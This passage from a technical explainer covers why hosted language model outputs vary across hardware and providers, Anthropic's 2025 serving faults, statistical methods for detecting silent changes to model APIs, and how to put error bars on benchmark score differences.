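These models are old, and many newer ones, such as Claude Opus 4.7, don't accept temperature 0. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 doesn't let users set a temperature either. The researchers therefore ran GPT-5 three times on the same task, writing test cases for 43 software requirements. Its success rate was close to 96% each time, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for 10 of the requirements. With models like these, evaluators can aim for a stable score but not identical text.

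### Differences between hosts of the same weights

Several companies may host the same published weights on different hardware and software. Some of the resulting differences are random and average out over many runs. Others shift the results in one direction, so repeating the test on the same host won't reveal them.

Hardware alone can change the text. Cooper and colleagues ran the same seven calculations on three NVIDIA GPUs (the A100, L40S and H100) with the manufacturer's standard software, which picks a different kernel for each. None gave identical results on all three GPUs, even in FP32. The chips' specialised circuits for matrix multiplication also round differently from one generation to the next. A batch-invariant mode therefore makes text repeatable on one type of GPU but not necessarily across types. Cooper and colleagues then wrote kernels that avoid these circuits and fix the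 order of every sum, which made the results identical on all three GPUs. Their kernels cover the matrix multiplications that make up most of the computation, but not attention.

Yuan and colleagues measured how such differences affect scores. They ran four small models at temperature 0 on 12 setups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. One reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, varied the most on AIME'24, a mathematics competition with 30 problems. Its scores had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points (a little under three problems) in BF16 and zero in FP32. On a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, the standard deviation in BF16 was only 1 point, even though the generated text differed between setups on more than 90% of the problems.

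Another part of the study suggests that a nine-point gap between hosts is due to chance rather than better hardware. When Yuan and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and averaged 64 runs on each setup, the standard deviation between setups on AIME'24 fell to 0.4 points, so the setups were about equally good on average. A single run at temperature 0 gives each setup one arbitrary result. Because that result may repeat when the same setup is run again, a chance difference between setups can look real.

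Some serving software compresses a model's weights to save memory and time, storing each one in 4 bits, which allow only 16 different values. The software rounds the weights once, so every request uses the same altered model. If compression makes the model worse at mathematics, averaging 64 runs will measure the loss more precisely but won't remove it.

Hosts can also use different chat templates, which serving software uses to turn a list of messages into a single text for the model. A template can add words that the evaluator didn't write. In the study by Yuan and colleagues, the prompts for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct began with a system prompt introducing the model as Qwen, while those for the DeepSeek models had no system prompt. If one host's template adds such a line and another's doesn't, the model receives different prompts for the same API request.

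The template for Llama 3.2 adds the current date to the prompt. Cooper and colleagues found this when a series of tests ran past midnight. The new date changed the output on up to 37.6% of prompts, which at first looked like a difference between GPUs. The researchers fixed the date for all their reported results. An evaluator who repeats a Llama 3.2 benchmark five months later on a host that uses this template sends the model a different prompt, even if the harness hasn't changed.

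Hosts may also set different context limits. Yuan and colleagues allowed their reasoning models up to 32,768 tokens per reply, and on AIME'24 the length of replies to the same problem typically varied by about 9,000 tokens between setups. A host with a lower limit would cut off some of these replies before the answer. A higher limit can also make answers to short texts worse, because some serving software extends the context window by rescaling how the model represents each token's position, and it applies the same rescaling to short texts.

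Customers usually can't see these choices, but outsiders can test for them by comparing a host's answers with those of a reference copy of the model.

### Anthropic's three faults in August and September 2025

A model's servers can differ even when only its developer serves it. In 2024, however, after users complained that Claude 3 had become worse, Anthropic's Jason Clinton replied that tens of thousands of identical servers all loaded the same unchanging file. "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen," he wrote in the reply, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog.

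Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains that the company serves Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's TPUs. It holds them to strict standards of equivalence, but in August and early September 2025 three faults in the serving system, rather than in the model's weights, made some replies worse.

The first fault, which began on 5 August, sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming context window of one million tokens. The fault affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests among its servers raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*.

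The second fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured its TPU servers. The servers sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in some English replies and obvious syntax errors in some code. The fault affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The third fault came from a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. Before drawing a token, Anthropic's software narrows the choice to the most likely ones, which it found using a fast approximate method. The compiler mixed 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, so different steps could identify different tokens as the most likely, and for certain batch sizes the approximate method returned completely wrong results. The software sometimes dropped the most likely token. If that happened to "408" at temperature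 0, the model would answer "418", which it should never do at that setting.

This fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks and probably some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. It was hard to reproduce because it came and went with unrelated changes, such as switching on debugging tools. A workaround had also hidden the fault from December 2024 until late August, when Anthropic removed the workaround because it believed it had fixed the cause.

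Anthropic switched to an exact but slightly less efficient method of finding the most likely tokens. This fix may itself have changed the output slightly. Anthropic said users might benefit from readjusting top-p, a setting that controls how many unlikely tokens the software discards.

Anthropic's own evaluations missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and may still reach the right answer. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted by InfoQ, objected that Anthropic was relying even more on evaluations when it seemed to lack ordinary software tests for the faulty code. His objection has some merit for the compiler fault, since a test that checked whether the most likely token was still available would have targeted that error. Such a test might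 still have missed the error if it used the wrong batch size.

Anthropic also stated that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. This is compatible with the batching effect, because although load changes the rounding, there is no obvious reason why that would make wrong answers more likely.

### Why a fault can affect one evaluator and miss another

Two careful evaluators who tested Sonnet 4 in the same week could have got different results because they used different platforms. At the peak rate of 16% on Anthropic's own API, about 80 requests in a 500-question benchmark would have gone to the wrong servers. On Amazon Bedrock, where the rate never exceeded 0.18%, the expected number was at most about one, and on Google's cloud platform it was practically zero. The output corruption and the compiler fault did not affect either of these outside platforms.

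Anthropic's routing also made the damage uneven, because once a request had gone to a wrong server, later messages in the exchange were likely to go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted, although misrouted messages never exceeded 16% of all requests.

Suppose a router sends 16% of requests to the wrong server, where accuracy is ten percentage points lower. If it routes each question independently, every evaluator's score drops by about 1.6 points. If it keeps each evaluator's whole run on one server, 84% of evaluators see no drop and 16% see the full ten points. The average drop is the same, but in the second case most evaluators would report that the model was fine and a few would report a large drop.

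Benchmarks of separate questions, each in a new conversation, are probably closer to the first case. An agent benchmark is more exposed because one task can involve dozens of messages, and a wrong server may handle nearly all of them. An evaluator who repeats a run on the same faulty servers may get the same low score, so narrow error bars from repeated runs can't rule out a serving fault.

An evaluator can check afterwards whether a run coincided with a known fault. Anthropic's incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), gives dates for some of the affected models and confirms that the problems reached the API. On 9 September, Anthropic wrote there that the routing fault had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests, and it published the 16% figure eight days later. Neither account lists the individual requests affected, so an evaluator with a suspiciously low score from 31 August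 would have to rerun the test.

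## How silent changes are detected from outside

Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the serving faults of August 2025, although the company could inspect every server. Outsiders see only replies, token counts and sometimes logprobs, so they have to infer a change from how the replies differ.

Asking a model what it is doesn't help much. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, repeatedly asked several open-weight models such questions. The models could name their family and developer, but correctly gave their size or numerical precision less than 5% of the time. A system prompt saying "You are LLaMA" usually made other models give the wrong name.

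### The problem as a two-sample test

An unchanged model can give different replies to the same question, so evaluators test for a change by comparing two sets of replies rather than two single replies. The sets might come from June and November, or from two hosts. Evaluators then calculate the p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if both sets came from the same distribution. They declare a change if the p-value falls below a threshold chosen beforehand, often 0.05.

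The threshold sets the rate of false alarms. At 0.05, an unchanged endpoint still fails 5% of tests. A test's power, the share of real changes it detects, rises with the number of replies and the size of the change.

Many of the methods below use a permutation test to find the p-value. The evaluator mixes the June and November replies, splits them at random into two new sets, and measures the difference between the sets. Doing this 1,000 times shows how large the difference tends to be when the dates don't matter. If ten of the random splits produce a difference at least as large as the one between the original June and November replies, the p-value is 0.01.

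The meaning of a positive result depends on what the endpoint's replies are compared with. For an open-weight model, the evaluator can run the published weights and check whether a host's replies match the output. For a closed model, the evaluator has only earlier replies or another endpoint that they trust. Comparing an endpoint's replies with its earlier ones can show that it changed, but not whether it served the advertised model in the first place.

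### Comparing whole replies

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that needs only the text of the replies. They measure how similar two replies are by counting the positions at which both have the same token. The distance between two endpoints P and Q, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is then:

MMD = (average similarity of two replies from P) + (average similarity of two replies from Q) − 2 × (average similarity of a reply from P and a reply from Q)

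Suppose the reply to "17 × 24 =" is a single token, and the probability of "408" is 0.73 in June and 0.60 in November. The only other reply is "418". Two June replies match with probability 0.73² + 0.27², or 0.606. Two November replies match with probability 0.520, and a June reply matches a November one with probability 0.546. The distance between the two months' replies is 0.606 + 0.520 − 2 × 0.546, or about 0.034. If nothing had changed, the three probabilities would be equal and the distance would be zero.

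Counting the positions where two replies match works better than checking whether the whole replies are identical, because long replies almost never are, even when they come from the same model. In simulations, Gao and colleagues had models continue 25 Wikipedia snippets for up to 50 tokens at temperature 1. With an average of ten replies per snippet, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed weights and watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written). It detected nearly every swap of one model for another, except between members of the Llama family, where power was about 75%.

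They then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in summer 2024. Because hosts commonly run models in 16-bit precision, they failed an endpoint only if its replies differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of Meta's weights. Eleven endpoints failed, including all four from Perplexity, three from Amazon Bedrock and two from Groq. At the 1% threshold, chance alone would be expected to produce fewer than one failure.

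A host can fail the test even when it uses the correct weights. Replies from Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's version about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did, but they were also unusually similar to one another. In one example, several of Perplexity's continuations began with the same publisher and year, while those from Meta's weights varied. Applying a lower temperature than the evaluator requested could produce this pattern without any change to the weights.

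Passing does not prove that a model is unmodified either. All of Together AI's endpoints passed, although the company disclosed at the time that it compressed some models. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, but the researchers did not share the work with any of the tested companies before publishing it.

### Tracking logprobs

Testing whole replies costs too much to repeat every hour on hundreds of endpoints. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, reduced the cost by sending the single letter "x" and requesting one token, with the logprobs of the most likely tokens. The prompt's content hardly matters, because fine-tuning (further training on new examples) or compression usually alters weights throughout the model, which shifts its probabilities even on unrelated text. Longer prompts, of up to 33 tokens, improved detection by only about one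 percentage point.

Logprobs vary slightly between identical requests, so the method compares averages:

*S* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*ā*ᵢ − *b̄*ᵢ|

Here *ā*ᵢ is the average logprob of token *i* in the first set of replies, *b̄*ᵢ is its average in the second, and *n* is the number of different tokens that appear in either. If a token is missing from one reply's list, it gets the lowest logprob on that list. A permutation test then turns *S* into a p-value.

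Suppose the average logprob of "408" falls from −0.31 to −0.36 and that of "418" rises from −1.31 to −1.20. *S* is then (0.05 + 0.11) / 2, or 0.08. If each logprob normally varies by about 0.01 between requests, ten replies from each date are more than enough to detect the change. In the text alone, the share of "408" would fall from 73% to 70%, and detecting that with 80% power would take about 3,500 replies from each date.

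To compare methods, the researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five small open-weight models by fine-tuning them, deleting weights or adding random noise. They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that it assigns a larger difference to a changed model than to an unchanged one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect method scores 1. The costs below are for sending every prompt once an hour for a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

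| Method | AUC (95% confidence interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions from MMLU | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |

Logprob tracking's advantage in cost is much clearer than its advantage in accuracy, since its interval overlaps with that of the algebra questions. The algebra test did well partly because it compares accuracy on each question separately, so gains on some questions can't hide losses on others. Model equality testing did worse here than in the simulations by Gao and colleagues, probably because many of the alterations were tiny. Some were a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation.

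### Thirty-seven suspected changes on 189 endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers, sending "x" every hour for more than four months. They did not follow every endpoint for the whole period, so they measured the total monitoring time in endpoint-years.

| Provider | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Endpoint-years | Changes per endpoint-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
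| Fireworks | 9 | 14 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 6 | 18 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Nebius | 7 | 36 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 11 | 71 | 13.0 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 1 | 14 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Total | 37 | 189 | 42.8 | 0.86 |

The 37 suspected changes affected 29 endpoints. Publishing a model's weights does not oblige the companies that host it to keep it unchanged, and 34 of the changes were on open-weight models. Most of the monitored endpoints served such models, but that explains only part of the imbalance. OpenAI, xAI and Azure together had 0.27 suspected changes per endpoint-year, while the other seven providers had 1.1.

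The absence of changes at OpenAI is probably not due to chance. At the overall rate, 6.9 endpoint-years would have produced about six changes, and the chance of seeing none would be about 0.3%. This calculation treats changes as independent, although a single software update can affect many endpoints at once. The result also applies only to OpenAI's own API, since one of the suspected changes was on GPT-4o hosted by Azure.

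The count of 37 changes leaves out small ones. The researchers compared each day's logprobs with the next day's and flagged a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An *S* of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average, so a single step of fine-tuning would normally go unflagged. A gradual rollout could also go undetected, because the logprobs would differ little from one day to the next. The total also counts some events twice, because two of the 37 changes appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model.

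OpenAI's metadata looks much less stable. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 observations of the system_fingerprint code from six OpenAI model names over two months. They judged that none of the names, including the dated snapshots, was stable enough to identify a fixed configuration. The two studies are compatible if OpenAI often changes its servers or software in ways that barely affect the output.

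### Prompts with two tied answers

Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter returned logprobs. For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens are tied as the most likely first token of the reply.

At temperature 0, most prompts are useless for detecting small changes to a model, because one token is clearly the most likely and stays so after the change. But if "408" and "418" are tied for the highest logit, rounding differences between requests determine which one appears, so the replies vary. Lowering one logit by 0.01 can then make the other token appear every time.

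At low temperatures, a tie between two tokens is very sensitive to small changes in their logits. If the first token's logit exceeds the second's by *d*, the softmax formula gives the first token probability *p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*d*/*T*)) at temperature *T*. At a tie, *p* is 0.5. If *d* rises to 0.01, *p* becomes 0.5025 at temperature 1 but 0.73 at temperature 0.01. For very small changes in *d*, the information in each reply is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*)/*T*². At a tie this equals 1/(4*T*²), which grows without limit as *T* approaches 0. Without a tie, *p* approaches 0 or 1 so quickly that the information approaches 0.

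Low-precision arithmetic rounds many logits to the same number, so exact ties are more common than they would be if logits could take any value. The order of addition also varies on busy servers, so near-ties can resolve differently from one run to the next. These effects prevent evaluators from getting identical text, but they also provide a sensitive test for silent changes. To find border inputs, Chauvin and colleagues send thousands of very short prompts three times each and keep those that get different replies. A search with 1,000 prompts found at least one border input on 73% of 131 commercial endpoints.

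The method first sends each chosen prompt 50 times to collect reference replies. Each later check collects three replies to each of five prompts, a combination selected in laboratory tests to balance accuracy and cost. This combination reached an AUC of 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The best of the other text-only methods scored 0.61 at that price.

One prompt would not be enough. If two tokens are equally likely, three replies will all match with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%, so a quarter of checks on an unchanged endpoint would look as if the tie had broken. With five independent prompts, the chance that all five ties look broken is 0.25⁵, or about 1 in 1,000, but the chance that at least one does is 76%. The evaluator therefore has to combine the results from all five prompts instead of raising an alarm over any one of them.

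Chauvin and colleagues detect changes by averaging a distance over the prompts. For each prompt, the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between each token's share of the reference replies and its share of the new ones. If the reference replies are split evenly between two tokens, three identical new replies give a distance of 0.5, and a two-to-one split gives 0.17. They would expect an average of 0.5 if the tie between tokens had broken on every prompt.

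The researchers monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. Over about 1,200 checks, the average would reach 0.5 about once by chance even if no endpoint had changed, so they reported a change only if the average stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least as long. Eight endpoints met this condition. One change was Together AI's redirect of a Mistral model, which the company's changelog confirms. Two others involved the same DeepSeek model on Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, shortly after Together AI redirected that model to a newer version. Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud may have done the same, but the researchers found no announcement from either.

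Eight changes in 3.3 endpoint-years is a rate of 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the logprob study. The second study covered mainly cheap endpoints, used a different threshold and lasted less than a month, so the higher rate is not good evidence that changes have become more common.

Chauvin also reports that the number of requests needed to find a border input approaches a limit as the temperature falls towards 0. At exactly 0, however, the number differs from that limit on many providers' endpoints. The researchers can't explain the difference, but it may come from special code that runs only at temperature 0. Until the cause is known, evaluators shouldn't treat 0 and 0.001 as interchangeable settings.

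### Favourite numbers and colours

Border inputs work best at temperature 0, which many newer models don't accept. Another approach is to ask a model many times to pick a random number, letter or colour. Each model picks certain answers more often than others, and *One Token Is Enough* (2026) shows that the distribution of these one-token answers can identify a model without logprobs.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, built a test for resellers on this idea. They ask five such questions 50 times each and compare the counts with 1,000 stored replies per question from an endpoint they trust. A chi-squared test, which measures how far the counts depart from what a shared distribution would produce, gives a p-value for each question. They then combine the five p-values so that one very small value can outweigh several unremarkable ones.

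The experiment covered every possible swap among 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Even for the hardest pair, the average p-value was about 0.005. A check of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models priced. These results show that the test can tell different models apart, including some from the same family. They provide much less evidence that it can detect small repairs to one model, which are the more likely silent change on a developer's own API. The test can also fail an endpoint that serves the right model with a different system prompt or different settings.

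For agents, *AgentProv* (2026) compares the tools a model chooses instead of the text it writes. In its experiments, tool choices were less sensitive than text to harmless changes in deployment. The method needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison.

### What defeats the tests

Providers can unintentionally block tests that rely on logprobs or one-token requests. According to Cai and colleagues, Anthropic, Amazon Bedrock and Mistral returned no logprobs in March 2025, while OpenAI returned up to 20 per token. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, though not on its own API. This made one-token requests through OpenRouter impossible and raised the cost of monitoring.

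Hidden reasoning makes it harder to use border inputs. A reasoning model's first token belongs to its reasoning, and the model may write hundreds of tokens that differ between requests before the visible answer begins. Chauvin and colleagues could not test two of OpenAI's open-weight models on Amazon Bedrock because the API hid the models' reasoning. When a provider returns the reasoning, they can compare its first word instead.

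A dishonest provider could recognise the test. An account that sends the letter "x" every hour is easy to spot, as are questions from a well-known benchmark. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could send such requests to the real model and everything else to a cheaper one. A benchmark run through that endpoint would get the real model's score, even though other users received the cheaper model. Chauvin and colleagues argue that providers have little to gain from this, because discovery would hurt their reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

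Tests that use ordinary-looking requests are harder for a provider to recognise. Zhu, Ye and colleagues designed one in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), but the evaluator must run an authentic copy of the model, so outsiders can't use it on closed models. A provider could also train a substitute to imitate the real model's answers to known probes. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) cites work in which such a substitute passed fingerprint tests that use a limited number of requests.

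Sending only some requests to another model weakens the evidence, even if the provider doesn't recognise the test. If a fraction *π* of requests goes to the other model, every difference in probability is multiplied by *π*, and the MMD, which is a squared distance, is multiplied by *π*². At 20% substitution, the MMD is 4% of its value for a complete swap, so the evaluator needs roughly 25 times as many replies to detect the substitution.

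Cai and colleagues applied model equality testing to mixtures of replies from Llama models and from versions compressed to 8 bits. When 20% of the replies came from the compressed version, the test's power fell to about 0.05. This equals its false-alarm rate, so it flagged the altered endpoint no more often than an unaltered one. For the smaller models, power stayed below 0.2 even when every reply came from the compressed version.

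Newer methods are better at detecting partial substitution, at least when the substitute is a clearly different model. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses questions about obscure facts that a model consistently gets right or consistently gets wrong. In simulations, it detected 95% of cases in which 15% of requests went to a substitute. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) detected 10% substitution on real providers with a few hundred requests. It first adjusts for harmless differences in effective temperature, then looks for replies that the genuine model would be very unlikely to write. It produced no more false alarms than intended on 26 honest endpoints, but the evaluator has to score the replies on a local copy of the model.

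An evaluator who knows both models can estimate what share of requests a provider diverts. If the genuine model returns the number 7 in 60% of replies, the substitute in 20%, and the endpoint in 52%, a fifth of the requests probably went to the substitute. Miao and colleagues use this principle across all five of their questions. The estimate applies only to the test requests, and a provider that recognises them may treat other traffic differently.

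Cai and colleagues see trusted hardware as a more secure solution. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that can issue a signed statement identifying the code and data it has loaded. A provider could use one to prove which weights produced a reply, but outsiders cannot force it to do so.

### From an alarm to a cause

Providers have not confirmed most of the changes detected in the field. Chauvin and colleagues asked four of the providers about changes they had detected early on using logprobs. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to share details, although Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The statistical evidence that the outputs changed is strong in these cases, but nobody outside the companies knows whether the cause was new weights, software or hardware.

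*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends an endpoint 800 short requests every few hours. In December 2025 it flagged a model hosted by Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. This is one of the few confirmed cases, and the cause was harmless, but the monitor would have raised the same kind of alarm if Parasail had replaced the model.

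Frequent checks also accumulate false alarms. With a threshold of 0.05, an evaluator who tests an unchanged endpoint every week has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Leshin and colleagues reduce this risk by adding up the evidence from successive checks and raising an alarm only when the total is large enough, but this delays the detection of subtle changes. In a controlled trial, the monitor detected a swap of models at the next check but needed 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

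Some endpoints have no stable period to use as a baseline. When Leshin and colleagues monitored the open-weight model Kimi K2 on several hosts in November 2025, nearly every check of DeepInfra's endpoint triggered an alarm, while checks of the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, triggered none. DeepInfra may have been spreading requests across different hardware or software. Even if every configuration behind such an endpoint performs equally well, it is a poor choice for evaluations because a real change would be hard to distinguish from the usual variation.

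### Alarms and benchmark scores

A detected change may not affect benchmark scores. One of the suspected changes on Chutes altered how tokens appeared as text but not their probabilities, probably because of a superficial edit to the tokenizer. Compression can also change the wording of replies without making many more of them wrong, and Cai and colleagues found that compressed models scored almost the same as the originals on benchmarks. As a test becomes more sensitive, more of its alarms will come from changes that no benchmark could measure.

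Gao and colleagues compared the MMD between pairs of endpoints with the gap in their accuracy on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. They found an R² of 0.392, meaning that MMD accounted for about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gaps. Some pairs had a large MMD but similar accuracy because both endpoints failed nearly every problem in different ways.

Large differences in score occur mostly where the provider has a motive to cheat. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that claim to offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 without regional restrictions. It found 17 of these services in the code of 187 academic papers. On the medical benchmark MedQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's API and about 37% through the three resellers tested. Eleven of 24 endpoints at these resellers failed a check of the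 model's identity. Passing the check offers only limited reassurance, since a reseller can switch models the next day.

Fang and colleagues audited 28 endpoints on six platforms and found a lower rate, with seven endpoints differing from their references. In the logprob study, the rate on OpenAI's API was zero. None of these percentages is an estimate for APIs in general, because each study chose its own providers, models and thresholds.

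A score can also change without setting off an alarm. A safety classifier that begins to block biology questions could lower a science score substantially without changing any reply to the prompt "x". A fault that affects 0.8% of requests, as Anthropic's routing error did at first, would hardly change a daily average of 24 replies. A provider could also make the model stop sooner, which might shorten its reasoning but leave the first token unchanged.

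Chauvin and colleagues recommend their method as a first check that leads to closer investigation, not as a replacement for benchmarks. A probe that costs cents a year can run every hour on every endpoint in a study. Daily benchmark panels measure the score itself but cost far more. If the probe raises an alarm, the evaluator knows roughly when the endpoint changed and can rerun the benchmark to check whether the change affected the score.

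## How to tell a real change in score from noise

When an evaluator reruns a benchmark, the new score can differ from the old one because of the choice of questions, randomness in the answers, or a change in the model, the harness or the grader. The first two are noise, and the evaluator can calculate how large a difference they usually produce. A larger difference suggests that the model, harness or grader has changed, but the evaluator needs further tests to find out which.

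Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two kinds of noise in one formula:

Var(score) = (Var(*x*) + E[σ²]) / *n*

Here *n* is the number of questions, *x* is the model's probability of answering a given question correctly, and σ² is the variance of a single grade around that probability. Var(*x*) is large if the model is much more likely to get some questions right than others. E[σ²], the average of σ² over the questions, is large if the model often gets a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next.

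Two models can both average 70% in different ways. One might have a 70% chance of answering any question correctly, while the other always answers the same 70% of questions correctly and fails the rest. On 500 questions drawn at random, both scores have a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or 2.0 percentage points. But if the evaluator repeats the same 500 questions, the second model gets the same score every time, so even a one-point drop would show that something had changed.

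### A fall from 70% to 66%

Suppose a model answers 350 of 500 questions correctly in June and 330 in November. An evaluator who has only the two totals must treat the runs as independent. The standard error of the difference is then:

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 500 + 0.66 × 0.34 / 500) = 0.029, or 2.9 points

The 4-point drop is only 1.4 times its standard error. Chance would produce a difference at least this large about 17% of the time, so the totals are weak evidence of a change.

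If both runs used the same questions, comparing the grades question by question makes it much easier to tell a real change from noise. Suppose 40 answers went from right to wrong, 20 went from wrong to right, and the other 440 grades stayed the same. The evaluator records each question's change as −1, +1 or 0. The average change is −0.04, a fall of 4 points, and its standard error is √((60/500 − 0.04²) / 500), or 1.5 points. The fall is 2.6 times its standard error, and a change at least that large would happen by chance about 1% of the time.

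Pairing helps because a question that is easy in June is usually easy in November too, so differences in difficulty largely cancel out. The benefit depends on how many grades change in total, as these four ways of falling from 70% to 66% show:

| Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Standard error (points) | Fall divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.9 | 4.6 |
| 40 | 20 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
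| 80 | 60 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 119 | 99 | 2.9 | 1.4 |

In the last row, the November grades are unrelated to the June ones, and pairing gives the same answer as treating the runs as independent.

Many published results include only totals. For these, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) offers a rule of thumb based on more than 100,000 pairs of models: the paired standard error of a difference is usually close to the standard error of one model's score. In the example above, that is about 2.0 points, which would make the fall borderline. Individual grades, where available, give a more reliable answer than this rule.

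All these calculations assume that the questions are independent. The mathematics benchmark MGSM has 2,500 questions, but they are 250 problems, each posed in several languages, and a model that fails a problem in French will often fail it in German. Miller found a standard error of 0.86 points when treating the questions as independent and 1.62 when grouping them by problem. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, grouping tripled the standard error. An evaluator who ignores the groups will mistake noise for change too often.

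### More answers per question

Asking every question *K* times and averaging the grades divides σ² by *K* but doesn't change Var(*x*). In Miller's example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Two answers per question reduce the variance of the score by a third and four reduce it by half, but the reduction can never exceed two-thirds.

Repetition is more useful for checking whether one model has changed. Miller gives a formula for the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference that a test will usually find. With a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, it is:

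*δ* = 2.8 × √((*ω*² + σ²_A/*K* + σ²_B/*K*) / *n*)

*ω*² measures how much the true gap between A and B varies from question to question. If A and B are different models, each will be better at some questions, so *ω*² is above zero. If they are the same unchanged model tested on two dates, the true gap is zero on every question, so *ω*² is zero. The table applies the formula to 500 questions, using Miller's illustrative values of 1/6 for each σ² and 1/9 for *ω*² between different models.

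| Answers per question in each run | Two different models | One model on two dates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4 points | 7.2 points |
| 10 | 4.8 points | 2.3 points |
| 50 | 4.3 points | 1.0 point |

The right-hand column applies when the evaluator wants to know whether the model has changed on these 500 questions. To claim that it has become worse at similar questions in general, the evaluator has to allow for *ω*² again, because the change may have affected this set more than most. Either way, ten answers to each of 500 questions are not 5,000 independent results, so the evaluator should average the ten grades for each question and calculate the standard error from the 500 averages.

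Wang gives a real example from SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software problems. The scores of two versions of a model in training differed by 1.7 standard errors when each version answered each problem once. After Wang averaged the results over five consecutive training checkpoints, the difference was 3.5 standard errors.

Setting the temperature to 0 is a poor alternative to repetition. Hosted models' outputs still vary at that setting, and Miller warns that it can increase the noise that comes from the choice of questions. Suppose that at temperature 1, a model's chances of answering different true/false questions correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature 0, the model always chooses the likelier answer, so every chance below one half becomes 0 and every chance above it becomes 1. This triples Var(*x*), the variance of those chances across questions, from 1/12 to 1/4.

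### The reliable change index

Repeated answers can also show which questions changed. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, adapts the reliable change index, which psychologists use to judge whether a patient's score has changed by more than the test's measurement error. Each benchmark question takes the place of a patient:

RCI = (*p*₂ − *p*₁) / S_diff

S_diff = √(SEM₁² + SEM₂²), where SEM = SD × √(1 − *r*)

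Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of correct answers that the old and new versions gave to the question. SEM is the standard error of measurement for one version. SD is the standard deviation of that version's shares across all questions, and *r* is their reliability. Cacioli estimated *r* by splitting each question's answers into two halves and measuring how well they agreed. An index above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as a reliable change.

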